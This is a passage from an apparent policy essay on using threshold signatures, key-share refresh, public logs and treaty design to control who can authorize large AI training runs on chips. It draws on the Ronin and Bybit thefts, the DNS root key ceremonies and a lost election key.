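A dishonest state could try to make the new shares unusable by choosing a curve that does not pass through zero. If its curve added 1 to the secret, the new shares would belong to the private key 14, and the chips would reject every signature made with them. To prevent this, each state publishes Feldman's check values for its curve but omits the one for the constant term, so the check fails unless the curve passes through zero. The combined check values for g are 8^3 and 8^5, which leave remainders of 100 and 14 when divided by 103. State 2, which received a total of 9, compares 8^9 with 100^2 × 14^4 and finds that both leave a remainder of 76.

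If a check fails, the recipient accuses the sender, who can answer by revealing the disputed point and proving that it matches the encrypted message sent earlier. The others can then see which of the two is lying, exclude the curve if the sender was at fault, and continue.

All the states have to switch to the new shares together, since a mixture of old and new ones produces an invalid signature. To prevent this, Sharma and Srivastava (2026), in *PIVOT*, have the holders agree on a certificate for each new set of shares, and every later request must name that certificate. Their protocol computes a different kind of keyed function, but the same precaution would suit signatures. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes refresh for a threshold version of ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature standard, so the technique is not limited to Schnorr signatures.

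Herzberg and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the holders in any one period, that everyone shares a clock, and that public messages reach everyone at once. The last two assumptions are optimistic for computers on the internet. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, gives a protocol that works even if an attacker delays messages. Governments could also have officials carry the points to one building in sealed envelopes.

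### How often to refresh

Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. If its shares are refreshed every week, an attacker has one week instead of five years to break into enough of the places that hold them. To estimate the benefit for nine states, suppose an intelligence service has a 10% chance each year of copying any given state's share, independently of the others, and loses access after each theft.

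| Time between refreshes | Chance of stealing five matching shares in ten years |
|---|---|
| Never refreshed | 83% |
| One year | 0.9% |
| Three months | 0.005% |
| One month | 0.00008% |

Even refreshing the shares once a year makes a very large difference. The smaller figures are too optimistic, though, because they depend on spies leaving and break-ins being independent.

A spy who keeps access to a state's signing computer can copy each new share. If the spies never lost access, the chance would return to 83% no matter how often the states refreshed the shares. Herzberg and colleagues count a computer that is infected during a refresh as compromised both before and after that refresh. Each state should therefore reinstall its signing computer from clean software before the refresh.

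When the states refresh their key shares, each state must also replace the keys that protect its messages to the others. Otherwise a spy who had stolen both a state's share and its decryption key could read the refresh messages and update the stolen share. Each state announces its new public key for messages in a statement signed with its old private key. A spy with the old private key could announce a false replacement, but the real state would also announce its own. The two validly signed, conflicting statements would be public proof of a break-in.

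Refreshing key shares doesn't protect against a flaw that lets spies into five states in the same week. If such a flaw had a 1% chance of turning up each year, the risk over ten years would be almost 10%, far above the risk figures for regular refreshes. Refreshing every three months, and after any suspected break-in, therefore seems frequent enough. States would gain more from using different computers and software from one another than from refreshing more often.

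If the chips count separate signatures, a state cannot replace its private key without changing its public key in every chip, so a key that spies stole eight years ago may still work. The 83% in the table would also apply to nine separate keys that nobody replaced. A state can avoid this problem by splitting its private key among several agencies and refreshing the shares. A thief would then have to break into enough agencies in each of five states between two refreshes. Nine keys split this way seem better than either a single shared key or nine undivided ones.

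### Old shares that survive

A refresh protects the key only if the states destroy their old shares. Combining the old shares of states 1, 3 and 5 still gives 13, which is still the private key, so spies who found those shares on three backup tapes could use them years later. The states also have to destroy their random curves and the points they received, because anyone who knows that state 1's share rose by 8 can work out its new share from the old one, or the old from the new.

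With a five-of-nine rule, the key stays safe if no more than four old shares from the same set survive, so at least five states must destroy theirs. No state can prove that it has done so. Bartusek and Raizes (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion*, point out that anyone who obtains ordinary data can copy it, and that the owner of a secret cannot detect that someone has collected enough shares to recover it. Inspectors could watch a state crush a disk, but they could not rule out that it had kept a copy of its share elsewhere.

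Bartusek and Raizes propose encoding the shares in quantum states, which a holder can destroy by measuring them in a particular way. The result of the measurement is a certificate of deletion that the dealer can check, and the deleted share remains useless even if an attacker later collects all the others. But the holders would have to keep fragile quantum states intact for months between refreshes, so the method is of little use to a treaty in the near future. A more practical option is to keep each share inside a tamper-resistant device that overwrites it at every refresh. The other countries would have to trust the device, but they could at least help inspect it.

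Five dishonest members can sign with their current shares, so they don't need old ones. Old shares that were not destroyed are mainly useful to thieves and to states that have since left the group.

### Passing shares to a new group

Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) shows how a mobile attacker can recover the key if departing members hand their shares to their successors. Suppose three shares recover the key and the attacker can control two computers in each group. It first controls A1 and A2 in the old group, then B2 and B3 in the new one. If A2 has given its share to B2, and A3 to B3, the attacker learns the shares of A1, A2 and A3, which are enough to recover the key.

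*Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) addresses the general problem of moving a secret to different holders under a different rule for who can recover it. The usual method, resharing, requires enough old holders to recover the key. Each multiplies their share by its weight and splits the result among the new holders, who each add up the pieces they receive to get their new share.

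Suppose states 1, 3 and 5 use their refreshed shares to pass the key to three new states, A, B and C, any two of which will be able to sign. Multiplying each share by its weight leaves 13, 5 and 12.

| Old holder | Its line | Point for A (x = 1) | Point for B (x = 2) | Point for C (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 13 + 2x | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| State 3 | 5 + 7x | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| State 5 | 12 + 14x | 9 | 6 | 3 |
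| Total | 13 + 6x | 2 | 8 | 14 |

A and B can now combine their totals with weights of 2 and −1 to get 2 × 2 − 8 = −4, which is equivalent to 13 modulo 17. The three-of-five rule has become a two-of-three rule with entirely different members, without anyone calculating the private key. Oasis' *Keymanager Secret Sharing*, written for a blockchain network, describes repeating this kind of handover at regular intervals, with the dealers deleting their data afterwards.

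Because old shares still work, if a treaty group moved from a five-of-nine rule to a seven-of-eleven rule, any five of the original nine members that had kept their old shares could still sign together. Resharing can lower the number of signers required, but it raises that number only if enough of the old holders destroy their shares. A state that joined later, partly because of the stricter rule, would have no way to check that they had. Resharing therefore suits routine changes, such as one friendly state taking over from another. To expel a hostile state or raise the threshold, the members should probably put a new public key in the chips, despite the trouble involved.

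### Theft, loss and deception

The right response depends on what has gone wrong.

| Event | Immediate effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Spies steal fewer than m shares | They cannot sign | Clean the computers and refresh the shares |
| Spies steal m or more matching shares | They can approve any run | Put a new public key in every chip |
| Holders lose shares | If fewer than m remain, nobody can sign | Rebuild the lost shares, or replace the public key if too few remain |
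| Holders are deceived about a document | Someone gets a valid approval for the wrong thing | Cancel that approval and change how holders check documents |

States will often not know how many shares spies have stolen. A government that finds spy software on its signing computer learns that its own share may have been stolen, but not whether any of the other eight were. Because refreshing the shares is much easier than replacing the public key, it makes sense to refresh at the first suspicion of theft and replace the key only on stronger evidence, such as a forged authorization.

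Lost shares are the easiest problem to solve. Suppose state 4 loses its new share, 7. If three other states sent it their shares, it could calculate the lost one, but it could also calculate the private key. In the solution by Herzberg and colleagues, the helpers first disguise their shares with a random curve that passes through zero at x = 4. If that curve is (x − 4)(x + 5), states 1, 3 and 5 add 16, 9 and 10 to their shares and send state 4 the results, 15, 5 and 8. The weights for finding the value at x = 4 are 2, 5 and 11, so state 4 calculates

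2 × 15 + 5 × 5 + 11 × 8 = 143

which leaves 7. If it tries to calculate the private key from the same numbers, it gets 10 instead of 13.

Having the other states restore a lost share reduces the need for backup copies, which thieves could steal. But a state that lost its share would then depend on its rivals, who could remove it from the group by refusing to help. They would also need to verify the request, since a spy posing as a state that had lost its share would otherwise receive a working one.

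### Five keys stolen from Ronin

A signing rule that looks strong can depend on a single organisation, as a theft from Ronin showed. Ronin is a blockchain built by the games company Sky Mavis. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which paid out when five of nine validators (computers with their own signing keys) had signed. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), thieves signed two false withdrawals on 23 March 2022 and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.

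Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains that the thieves compromised one employee through targeted phishing and used that access to reach the company's validators. The fifth signature came from a validator run by another organisation, Axie DAO. In November 2021 Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf, to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

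The thieves needed keys from five validators and got all five through one company's systems. A refresh would not have helped, because they took all the keys at once. States could create the same weakness if a small country let an ally run its signing computer, or lent the ally its signing powers during a staff shortage. Any such permission should expire automatically.

After the theft, Ronin raised the threshold from five to eight and began adding validators, aiming for 21 within three months. It had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling behind, and under an eight-of-nine rule, two missing signatures would stop every withdrawal.

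### Replacing a stolen key in the chips

Ronin replaced the Sky Mavis validators two days after it discovered the theft. States could not replace the public key in millions of AI chips that quickly. If the stolen key could sign the order to replace the public key, thieves could forge that order and lock the states out, as they could if the signature algorithm were broken.

The chips therefore need a second public key from the start, used only for replacing the first. States could keep the shares of its private key offline in vaults, and might require seven of nine signatures instead of five. They would also need to make owners install the replacement key. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each operating licence could specify the oldest version of the rules it works with. If the replacement key came with a new version, chips on weekly licences would have to accept it within about a week or stop.

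This works only if the thieves cannot also sign licences. If they can, an owner working with them could refuse the update and keep running on forged licences. States should therefore use different keys for licences and for run authorizations, and keep the shares on different computers. As a last resort, designers could give each public key an expiry date at the factory, though that requires a clock the owner cannot reset. If the public key were fixed permanently, as Petrie prefers for embedded off-switches, the states would have to find and remove the chips.

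### Bybit's deceived signers

In February 2025 thieves took over 400,000 units of ether and a related currency, worth more than $1.5 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without stealing any of its signing keys. Bybit (2025) reported that the attackers had disguised what the signers saw during a routine transfer from a wallet that needed several signatures. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea within a week, and Ronin says the FBI also attributed the 2022 theft to North Korean hackers.

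*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how attackers took over a Bybit wallet that required at least three signers. The signers used a web page run by another company, Safe. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page, which still worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When the signers approved what looked like an ordinary transfer, they were signing an order that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire* dates the alteration to 19 February, two days before the theft.

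More signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same page. Rivas and colleagues think a careful check of the data on the signers' own devices could have prevented the theft, but the crucial part was not human-readable. A run description has the same weakness, because the states sign a hash of it. Each state should calculate that hash with its own software from the copy its officials reviewed, and compare it with the one on its signing device. The device could also show the FLOP budget, number of chips and dates in plain words. This is practical for twenty authorizations a year but not for billions of licences.

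Rivas and colleagues also suggest automatically checking each transaction against fixed policies, and think a simpler wallet that could only make transfers might have prevented the theft. In Bybit's wallet, the same signatures could approve a payment or hand over control of the whole wallet. A key for authorizing training runs should not be able to change the chips' rules or their list of signers. Someone who deceived five governments would then get one unauthorized run instead of permanent control of the chips.

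Attackers can also deceive people face to face. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis of a $285 million theft, describes attackers who used false identities and built relationships in person. Someone posing as a safety expert who gained the trust of several governments could do more damage than a fake web page.

Two weeks before the Bybit theft, an engineer at Trail of Bits, the security company that published *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), predicted that any billion-dollar theft that year would come from poor operational security rather than a flaw in a blockchain program. Governments should be able to guard a few signing computers better than a games company or an exchange does. But their opponents could include intelligence services with far more resources than North Korea's, and control of the largest AI models may be worth more to them than $1.5 billion.

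### Public logs of authorizations

A chip cannot recognise an authorization signed with stolen keys, because the signature is valid. The states could recognise it by comparing it with their own records, provided they saw it. One way to make sure they do is to have the chips accept only authorizations that appear in a public log:

1. The states send each run authorization to several independent log keepers, who publish its serial number, FLOP budget and hash.
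2. The log keepers arrange all the entries in a Merkle tree and sign the hash at the top, along with the date.
3. The owner gives the chip the authorization, the signed top hash and a short chain of hashes that links the two.
4. The chip checks all of these and waits, perhaps for three days after publication, before starting the run.

With 1,000 entries, the chain has only ten hashes, or 320 bytes. A developer could use the chips for other work during the wait. Thieves would have to publish their forgery three days in advance or find chips that did not check the log. The hash would keep the run description private, but a state that found an unfamiliar entry would know something was wrong.

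The log keepers could show the thieves' chips a secret version of the log. To make this harder, the chips could require signatures from several keepers, none of whom holds a share of the authorization key, so that thieves would need to steal the keepers' signing keys as well as the key shares. The states could also regularly compare the top hashes they had received.

With counted signatures, a state that sees its own signature on a run it doesn't recognize knows at once that someone has used its key. A forgery made with a shared key is harder to trace. If only four of the nine states say they took part, either a fifth is lying or someone has stolen shares, and the signature cannot show which.

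A log is useful only if somebody reads it. The Ronin withdrawals were on a public ledger, but the company had no proper system for monitoring large outflows. It discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether. Bybit noticed its loss on the day of the theft, and according to Coinspeaker's *Bybit’s Ethereum Cold Wallet Hacked in $1.46B Breach*, an outside investigator was the first to flag the suspicious transfers. Each state could check twenty authorizations a year with very little effort.

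Both companies found out only after the money was gone, but states would have more time to stop a training run. If the states took six days to notice a forgery, as Ronin did, almost 80% of a 29-day run would remain, and they could refuse to renew the chips' weekly licences. A three-day run would already have finished, so the waiting period before the start matters more for smaller runs.

A log may expose an unauthorized run without showing who was responsible. Petrie and Aarne note that a state would probably need evidence from every device that contains its private key to prove that it had not signed. If thieves copied its key, the state would struggle to prove its innocence. A state that had secretly approved a dangerous run could also falsely claim that its key had been stolen.

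## Collusion, refusal and defection by the states that hold keys

If m states agree to misuse their keys, they produce a valid signature, and chips cannot distinguish it from one that followed an honest review. A smaller group can do harm by refusing to sign, and a state with the chips on its territory may try to run them without a signature.

### Secret approval by enough states

Suppose five of nine states approve a run for their own use and do not tell the other four. Requiring more keys makes such collusion harder to arrange, but any group with enough keys to approve a run can still do so dishonestly. Designers can only make the approval visible and show which states gave it.

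In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, Boneh and Komlo call counted signatures accountable, because they identify every signer, and FROST signatures private. They also propose a scheme that combines both properties. In outline, the signers make an accountable signature, encrypt it, and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted signature is valid. A chip would check only the proof. The public learns nothing about the signers, but anyone with a separate tracing key can decrypt the signature and identify them.

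| | Shared key (FROST) | Counted signatures | Traceable private signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can identify the signers from the signature | Nobody | Everyone | Whoever has the tracing key |
| Size under a five-of-nine rule | 64 bytes | 320 bytes | About 1,150 bytes |

Rival states would have to agree on who may trace. If using the tracing key took five of the nine states, the four states outside a five-state conspiracy could not use it. Any four states would therefore have to be able to trace, but they could then also unmask the signers of an honest approval. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) proposes decentralized tracing, which removes the need for a single trusted tracer but does not solve this problem. Counted signatures seem better for a treaty, since the signers' privacy would be unreliable anyway.

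The signers can be identified only if someone outside the conspiracy sees the signature. Public logs can ensure this, and Sigsum already provides one for software. If a project claims to have no secret releases, anyone can check this by comparing the releases on its website with the log. A log would also expose a state that publicly agreed to stricter rules but secretly extended the old ones, provided the chips accepted only logged extensions.

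A log with only a few keepers is vulnerable to collusion too. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) points out that an attacker could defeat the public logs for website certificates by secretly obtaining the keys of one certificate issuer and two log servers. The paper proposes that devices accept a statement only if many independent witnesses have also signed it. A witness's signature confirms that it has seen the statement and found no obvious error, not that it approves. The prototype collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds. A device can check the signatures without an internet connection, which would suit an isolated data centre.

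If every witness answers to one of the nine governments, this protection creates a new veto. To guarantee that an outsider sees every approval, the chips must reject a run signed only by the five conspirators' witnesses. The other four states can then block any run by ordering their witnesses not to sign, although under a five-of-nine rule it should take five states to block one. Universities, newspapers and other witnesses in countries without keys would reduce this problem. A few dozen witnesses could sign separately, without the more complicated protocol that thousands would need.

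With such witnesses, five states can still approve a dangerous run, but they have to do so openly. That might not deter them, and under a five-of-nine rule the other four would have lost the vote. The same five states should not be able to sign a rule removing the witness check, or they could use one visible vote to make all later approvals secret.

### Withheld signatures as leverage

A blocking group can demand something in return for its signatures, and if licences are specific to each chip, it can single out one state. Refusing to license 100,000 H100s for three months would waste about $1.2 billion in rent at the price used earlier.

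In the worst case that Aarne and Petrie describe, a state that has secretly freed its own chips from the rules refuses to sign the next update. This could shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept running. They also mention, as an argument for leverage, that a blocking group could demand a fairer share of the benefits of AI or stricter safety rules. But a government that wanted a trade concession would probably give the same reasons for refusing to sign.

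One remedy is a baseline of computation that nobody can revoke, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. It could take two forms:

- A small cluster with a slow connection to the outside could run anything. If the limit were 128 H100s, each cluster would need about 62 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP.
- Chips could always run certain approved programs, such as a particular AI model with its safeguards in place or a common scientific simulation.

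If the approved programs included the most popular models, most chips that serve customers could work without a licence. A refusal would then stop new development but leave existing services running, so the blocking group would have much less to bargain with.

The baseline is hard to correct, because nobody can reliably force owners to update it. A loophole in the definition of a small cluster could last as long as the chips. Petrie and colleagues also warn that people may discover how dangerous a model is long after its release, when the permission to run it can no longer be revoked. A state that could grant such permissions alone could exempt its own models from the common rules, so the permissions would also need several signatures. For these reasons, Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into the first devices.

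Another remedy is the any-state licence described earlier. It would keep a blocking group from shutting down a member's industry, but it would also let any major state keep a smuggler's chips running. The states could limit this risk by using such licences only for ordinary work and requiring five of nine signatures for large training runs. A log could also make it easier to prove that no state has licensed a missing chip. If chips accepted only logged licences, the absence of an entry would be good evidence.

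Petrie and colleagues also suggest that states could hold no keys to one another's chips. Each state would instead commit its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, provided its rivals did the same. It could not undo the commitment, and the others could verify it. Each would renew well before the period expired, so a failure to renew would warn the others. Neither side would want to commit first, but they could take turns committing part of their stock. If each turn covered 10% of a side's chips, the shares committed by the two sides would never differ by more than 10 percentage points. This seems the best protection against extortion, but any state can leave at the end of a period.

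### A host state that stops obeying

A government that controls the building can expel the inspectors and order its engineers to remove the controls. The time the keys then give other states to respond depends mainly on how fast the engineers work. If the site has 100,000 H100s and the engineers free 1,000 a day, with each chip joining the forbidden run at once, the run would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 76 days, compared with 29 days if all the chips had been free from the start. At 10,000 chips a day, the run would take about 34 days, so the controls would add only five. A software flaw that unlocks every chip at once would remove almost all of the delay.

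A state could also try to cheat by secretly slipping compromised devices into production. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly test about one in a thousand finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the chance that the sample included at least one would be 63%. With 10,000 it would be 99.995%, although the test would still have to detect the flaw. Sampling therefore works well against a large secret cluster, but it does little to stop a state from copying a finished model out of the controlled chips, which may require compromising only one device.

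A state can also gain an advantage without tampering if owners can choose when to install new rules. It can wait until its rivals have accepted a stricter version and keep running the old one. If each version expires, this advantage lasts at most until the old version does.

A state that can make its own chips can leave more gradually by making some without the controls. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggest that an agreement could deliberately prevent any state from building one. New factories take years to build, so other states would probably have time to react.

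Time helps only if the other states are willing to respond. They could stop supplying chips and spare parts, impose sanctions or resume their own training. But if every large run needs all nine signatures, they cannot legally resume training without the defector's approval. Under a five-of-nine rule, the other eight could authorize their own runs within days.

### When keeping an agreement pays

In Aarne and Petrie's model of two rival blocs, described earlier, a bloc should keep the agreement if (1 − p) × q × w is less than 1. Here p is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, q is the chance that the first bloc to defect wins the race, and w is the value of winning compared with the status quo. The table gives the value of p above which a bloc should keep the agreement.

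| Chance that the first defector wins (q) | Risk needed if w = 1.5 | Risk needed if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | None | 9% |
| 75% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% |

The last row gives the risk above which even certain victory would not justify a race. Aarne and Petrie state this limit as 1/w, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/w. With w = 1.5, the limit is therefore 33% rather than 67%, so restraint is easier to justify than their stated limit implies.

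Their value of 1.5 for w is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put w between 2 and 10, while one that cared little for further gains would put it near 1. They put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate for outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They raise the figure because the survey estimate also covered futures in which states cooperate, and because a race could also cause a great-power war that fell short of extinction.

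These are reasonable starting points, but a government would use its own estimates. The model also assumes that losing the race is no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth half as much as the status quo, the risk needed with q = 75% and w = 1.5 would rise from 11% to 20%.

The same calculation applies to joining an agreement. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning should join if it estimates the risk at more than 17%. If it estimates the risk at 10%, it values the race at 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. The weaker state values the race at only 0.27, so it has good reason to offer concessions that make up the difference for the leading state.

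But the weaker state may not be satisfied with the status quo. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and recommends that the United States be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. An authorization scheme that blocked the follower's runs as readily as the leader's could preserve the existing gap and so strengthen China's objection.

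The value of q also explains why Aarne and Petrie expect verification alone to be more stable than enforced rules in most cases. A fast response keeps q near 50%, but q could be much higher if honest states first had to free their own chips from those rules. At w = 1.5, restraint is the better choice at every level of risk if q is 55%, but only at risks above 26% if q is 90%.

Verification alone is risky because, if the agreement collapsed, both blocs would have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately use the methods they had banned. Enforced rules would slow the resulting race. In the model, a more dangerous race makes defection less attractive, but it also makes the consequences worse if a bloc does defect.

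The case against enforced rules is strongest when every state must approve a change, because a defecting state can then keep the others' chips locked by refusing. If five of nine signatures were enough to relax the rules, honest states could respond almost as quickly as under verification, but five colluding states could also relax them.

### If a short violation could be decisive

Relying on verification alone becomes dangerous if a state could gain a decisive advantage before anyone responded. Aarne and Petrie accept that enforced rules might then be more stable, because they would prevent the violation rather than just detect it. But if detection were almost immediate, the state might have to complete the decisive action within hours, which they did not find plausible in April 2025. Even a million H100s would need about three days for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

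The time available to respond to a secret defection could shrink as an agreement goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two states, a leader and a follower six months behind, that both pause AI development while their stocks of computing power double every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. In this example, closer monitoring can compensate until month 18.9, after which it costs more than the agreement is worth to the two states. If the leader needed two months to restart its own program, that point would come at month 10.9.

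Chip controls can slow honest states as well as the defector. In the earlier example, freeing 1,000 chips a day delayed the defector by 47 days. Honest states would lose more time than they gained if they needed two months to unlock their own chips, but they would keep nearly all of the extra time if they could authorize their own runs within days.

Gan's model also shows that monitoring can deter a state from cheating even if it would probably not detect the cheating in time. In the example, compliance is worth 2.5, an unanswered violation 3.2, and a violation that leads to a race 1.0. At the start, a 32% chance of detection within the 12 months makes cheating worth no more than compliance, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. But a state that did cheat would have about a two in three chance of success. Cutting that chance to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring, which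 is more than either state would choose. If one success could be decisive, this is a strong argument for controls that physically delay the run.

The two models also differ on how the risk of catastrophe affects cooperation. In Aarne and Petrie's, a greater risk always makes cooperation more attractive, because the other bloc is certain to respond to a violation by racing. In Gan's, the other state can choose whether to respond that way. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart does not deter violations. In that version, safety research has to make a race less dangerous before the threat becomes credible, and an agreement can hold only between about month 6 and month 10.

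Gan chose these values to illustrate the argument, not to forecast dates. In the main example, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first after a successful violation, so overtaking it matters only if a temporary lead is valuable. The point about credibility still seems important, because operating licences offer a less dangerous response than a race. After 30 days in the earlier example, 70,000 of the defector's 100,000 chips would still need licences, and with weekly renewal the other states could stop those chips within about a week. That could shut down much of the defector's commercial AI, but the 30,000 chips its engineers had already freed would keep training.

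## How joint signing works in existing institutions

Three institutions that require several people to act together have run into problems that models of rival states leave out, such as jammed locks, cancelled flights and misplaced keys. Researchers at Sandia worked on a harder case, in which each party expects the other to cheat.

| Case | Who has to act together | Speed | Main failure or limit | Relations between the parties |
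|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet root key | Three of seven officers, with the operator's staff | Four planned ceremonies a year; two or three days in an emergency | A jammed safe, then a pandemic | Volunteers who trust one operator |
| Cryptographers' election | All three trustees; two of three since then | One count after a month of voting | A lost key | Colleagues |
| Arbitrum Security Council | Nine of twelve members | About sixty hours after a theft | Most of the stolen money was out of reach | Members of one elected body |
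| Treaty-monitoring data | Every party, to forge a record | Automatic | Cannot detect a sensor that someone has fooled | Adversaries |

### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Signatures let the computers that look up names for users, called resolvers, detect forged answers. Each level authenticates the keys of the level below, and the chain starts with a single key at the top, the root key signing key. IANA, the part of the internet coordinating body ICANN that manages the root, keeps copies of this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California.

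Each site has its own group of seven crypto officers, and any three of them can activate a device. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the officers must not be affiliated with ICANN, with the body that operates the key for ICANN, or with Verisign, which maintains the root zone. Another seven people hold recovery shares, five of which can unlock the encrypted backups after a disaster. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists fourteen officers from thirteen countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. A Chinese volunteer has held a recovery share since 2010, and a Russian served as an officer from 2010 to 2023. These people are members of the technical community and do not represent their governments.

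A typical ceremony takes place once a quarter:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
2. On the day, two controllers open two safes. One contains the signing device and the other contains the officers' deposit boxes.
3. Each officer unlocks a box and takes out a smart card. According to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*, the box also needs a second key, which the ceremony administrator holds.
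4. Three cards activate the device, and it signs Verisign's keys.
5. IANA sends the signatures to Verisign, which uses them in slots of about ten days.

An outside auditor attends, and the public can watch online. IANA invites more than three officers in case someone's flight is late. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the protection comes from the safes and the people in the room.

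The officers take home only the metal keys to their boxes. The cards stay on site, and each signing device contains the whole root key, so this is not a threshold signature. In 2008 the US government considered a closer equivalent, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several organisations would each have held a share of the root key. In the existing system, one operator owns the devices and controls the building, so the three-of-seven rule is only as reliable as that operator.

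### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a key signing ceremony in California, staff found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said there was no risk to the contents. The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith drilled the safe open and the ceremony went ahead on 16 February. The delay did no harm because the officers were signing keys for the following quarter.

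Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. According to Domain Incite (2020), resolvers that checked signatures would have begun to reject genuine answers in July if nobody had signed new keys. IANA considered asking officers to send in their keys, or drilling open their deposit boxes. In a mailing-list reply, Myasoedov (2020) warned that using the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the system.

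Four holders handed their credentials to IANA staff, who acted in their place for this ceremony. IANA had chosen the holders partly because they did not work for it. ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* (2020) explains that the system normally spreads the roles among different people and places to reduce the risk of collusion. The staff also signed keys covering nine months instead of three, to postpone the next ceremony, as Kühne (2020) reported.

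That was a sensible solution for people who trusted IANA, and the holders had agreed to it. If rival states copied it, they would create the same weakness that let thieves take five of Ronin's keys through one company. The officers also had no practical way to stop IANA from opening the boxes. They relied on its good faith and on the likelihood that outsiders would notice if it opened them.

At ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), a speaker said that the quarterly ceremonies test the officers' cards but that nobody regularly tested the recovery cards. Their holders only confirmed once a year that they still had them. Three faulty recovery cards would make the backups unreadable, because only four usable recovery shares would remain. IANA now expects each recovery holder to travel to a ceremony every five years to test or update the card, according to its *Trusted Community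 Representative Roles*.

### Replacing the root key

ICANN has replaced the root key only twice. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, reports that ICANN postponed the first replacement by a year, to October 2018. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that IANA generated a key for the second replacement in April 2023, but then changed to new signing devices and had to generate another in April 2024.

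ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025, 21 months before using it. Resolvers can learn a new key automatically if they see it validly signed by the old one for at least 30 days. According to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that reported their status had learned the new key by July 2026.

The root zone switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, though it had reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated failures. One administrator reported that mail servers running an older operating system could no longer look up signed names, and a router owner found that the router's software had only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January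 2027.

This is encouraging for replacing a public key in millions of AI chips, because the operators of many independent machines made the change with little disruption. But those operators wanted it to succeed, since their users would have lost service if it failed. The owner of an AI chip might prefer to keep the old key, especially if someone had stolen the matching private key and was selling forged licences. The long overlap also suits a planned replacement much better than an urgent one after a theft.

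IANA plans to generate its next key in April 2027, switching to an elliptic-curve algorithm, and to retire the present type of key in 2029. The new key will not withstand a large quantum computer either. Replacing keys is so slow that states would probably need to start preparing for the next algorithm soon after installing the current one.

### A lost key in a cryptographers' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its officers and directors with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. In 2025 it appointed three trustees, each with a separate private key, and required all three keys to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes. According to the IACR's announcement, reproduced in the mailing-list message *When your security is too secure*, one trustee irretrievably lost a key,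 so the association could not obtain the final tally.

According to heise's *WTF*, the association had to discard a month of voting for seven positions. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, identifies the trustee as Moti Yung, a co-author of the 1991 paper on mobile attackers described earlier, so expertise in cryptography evidently does not prevent this kind of mistake. AllMind's *Oops. Cryptographers cancel election results after losing decryption key* reports that Yung resigned as trustee and that the association reran the election, with voting until 20 December, and decided that two of the three trustees would be enough in future.

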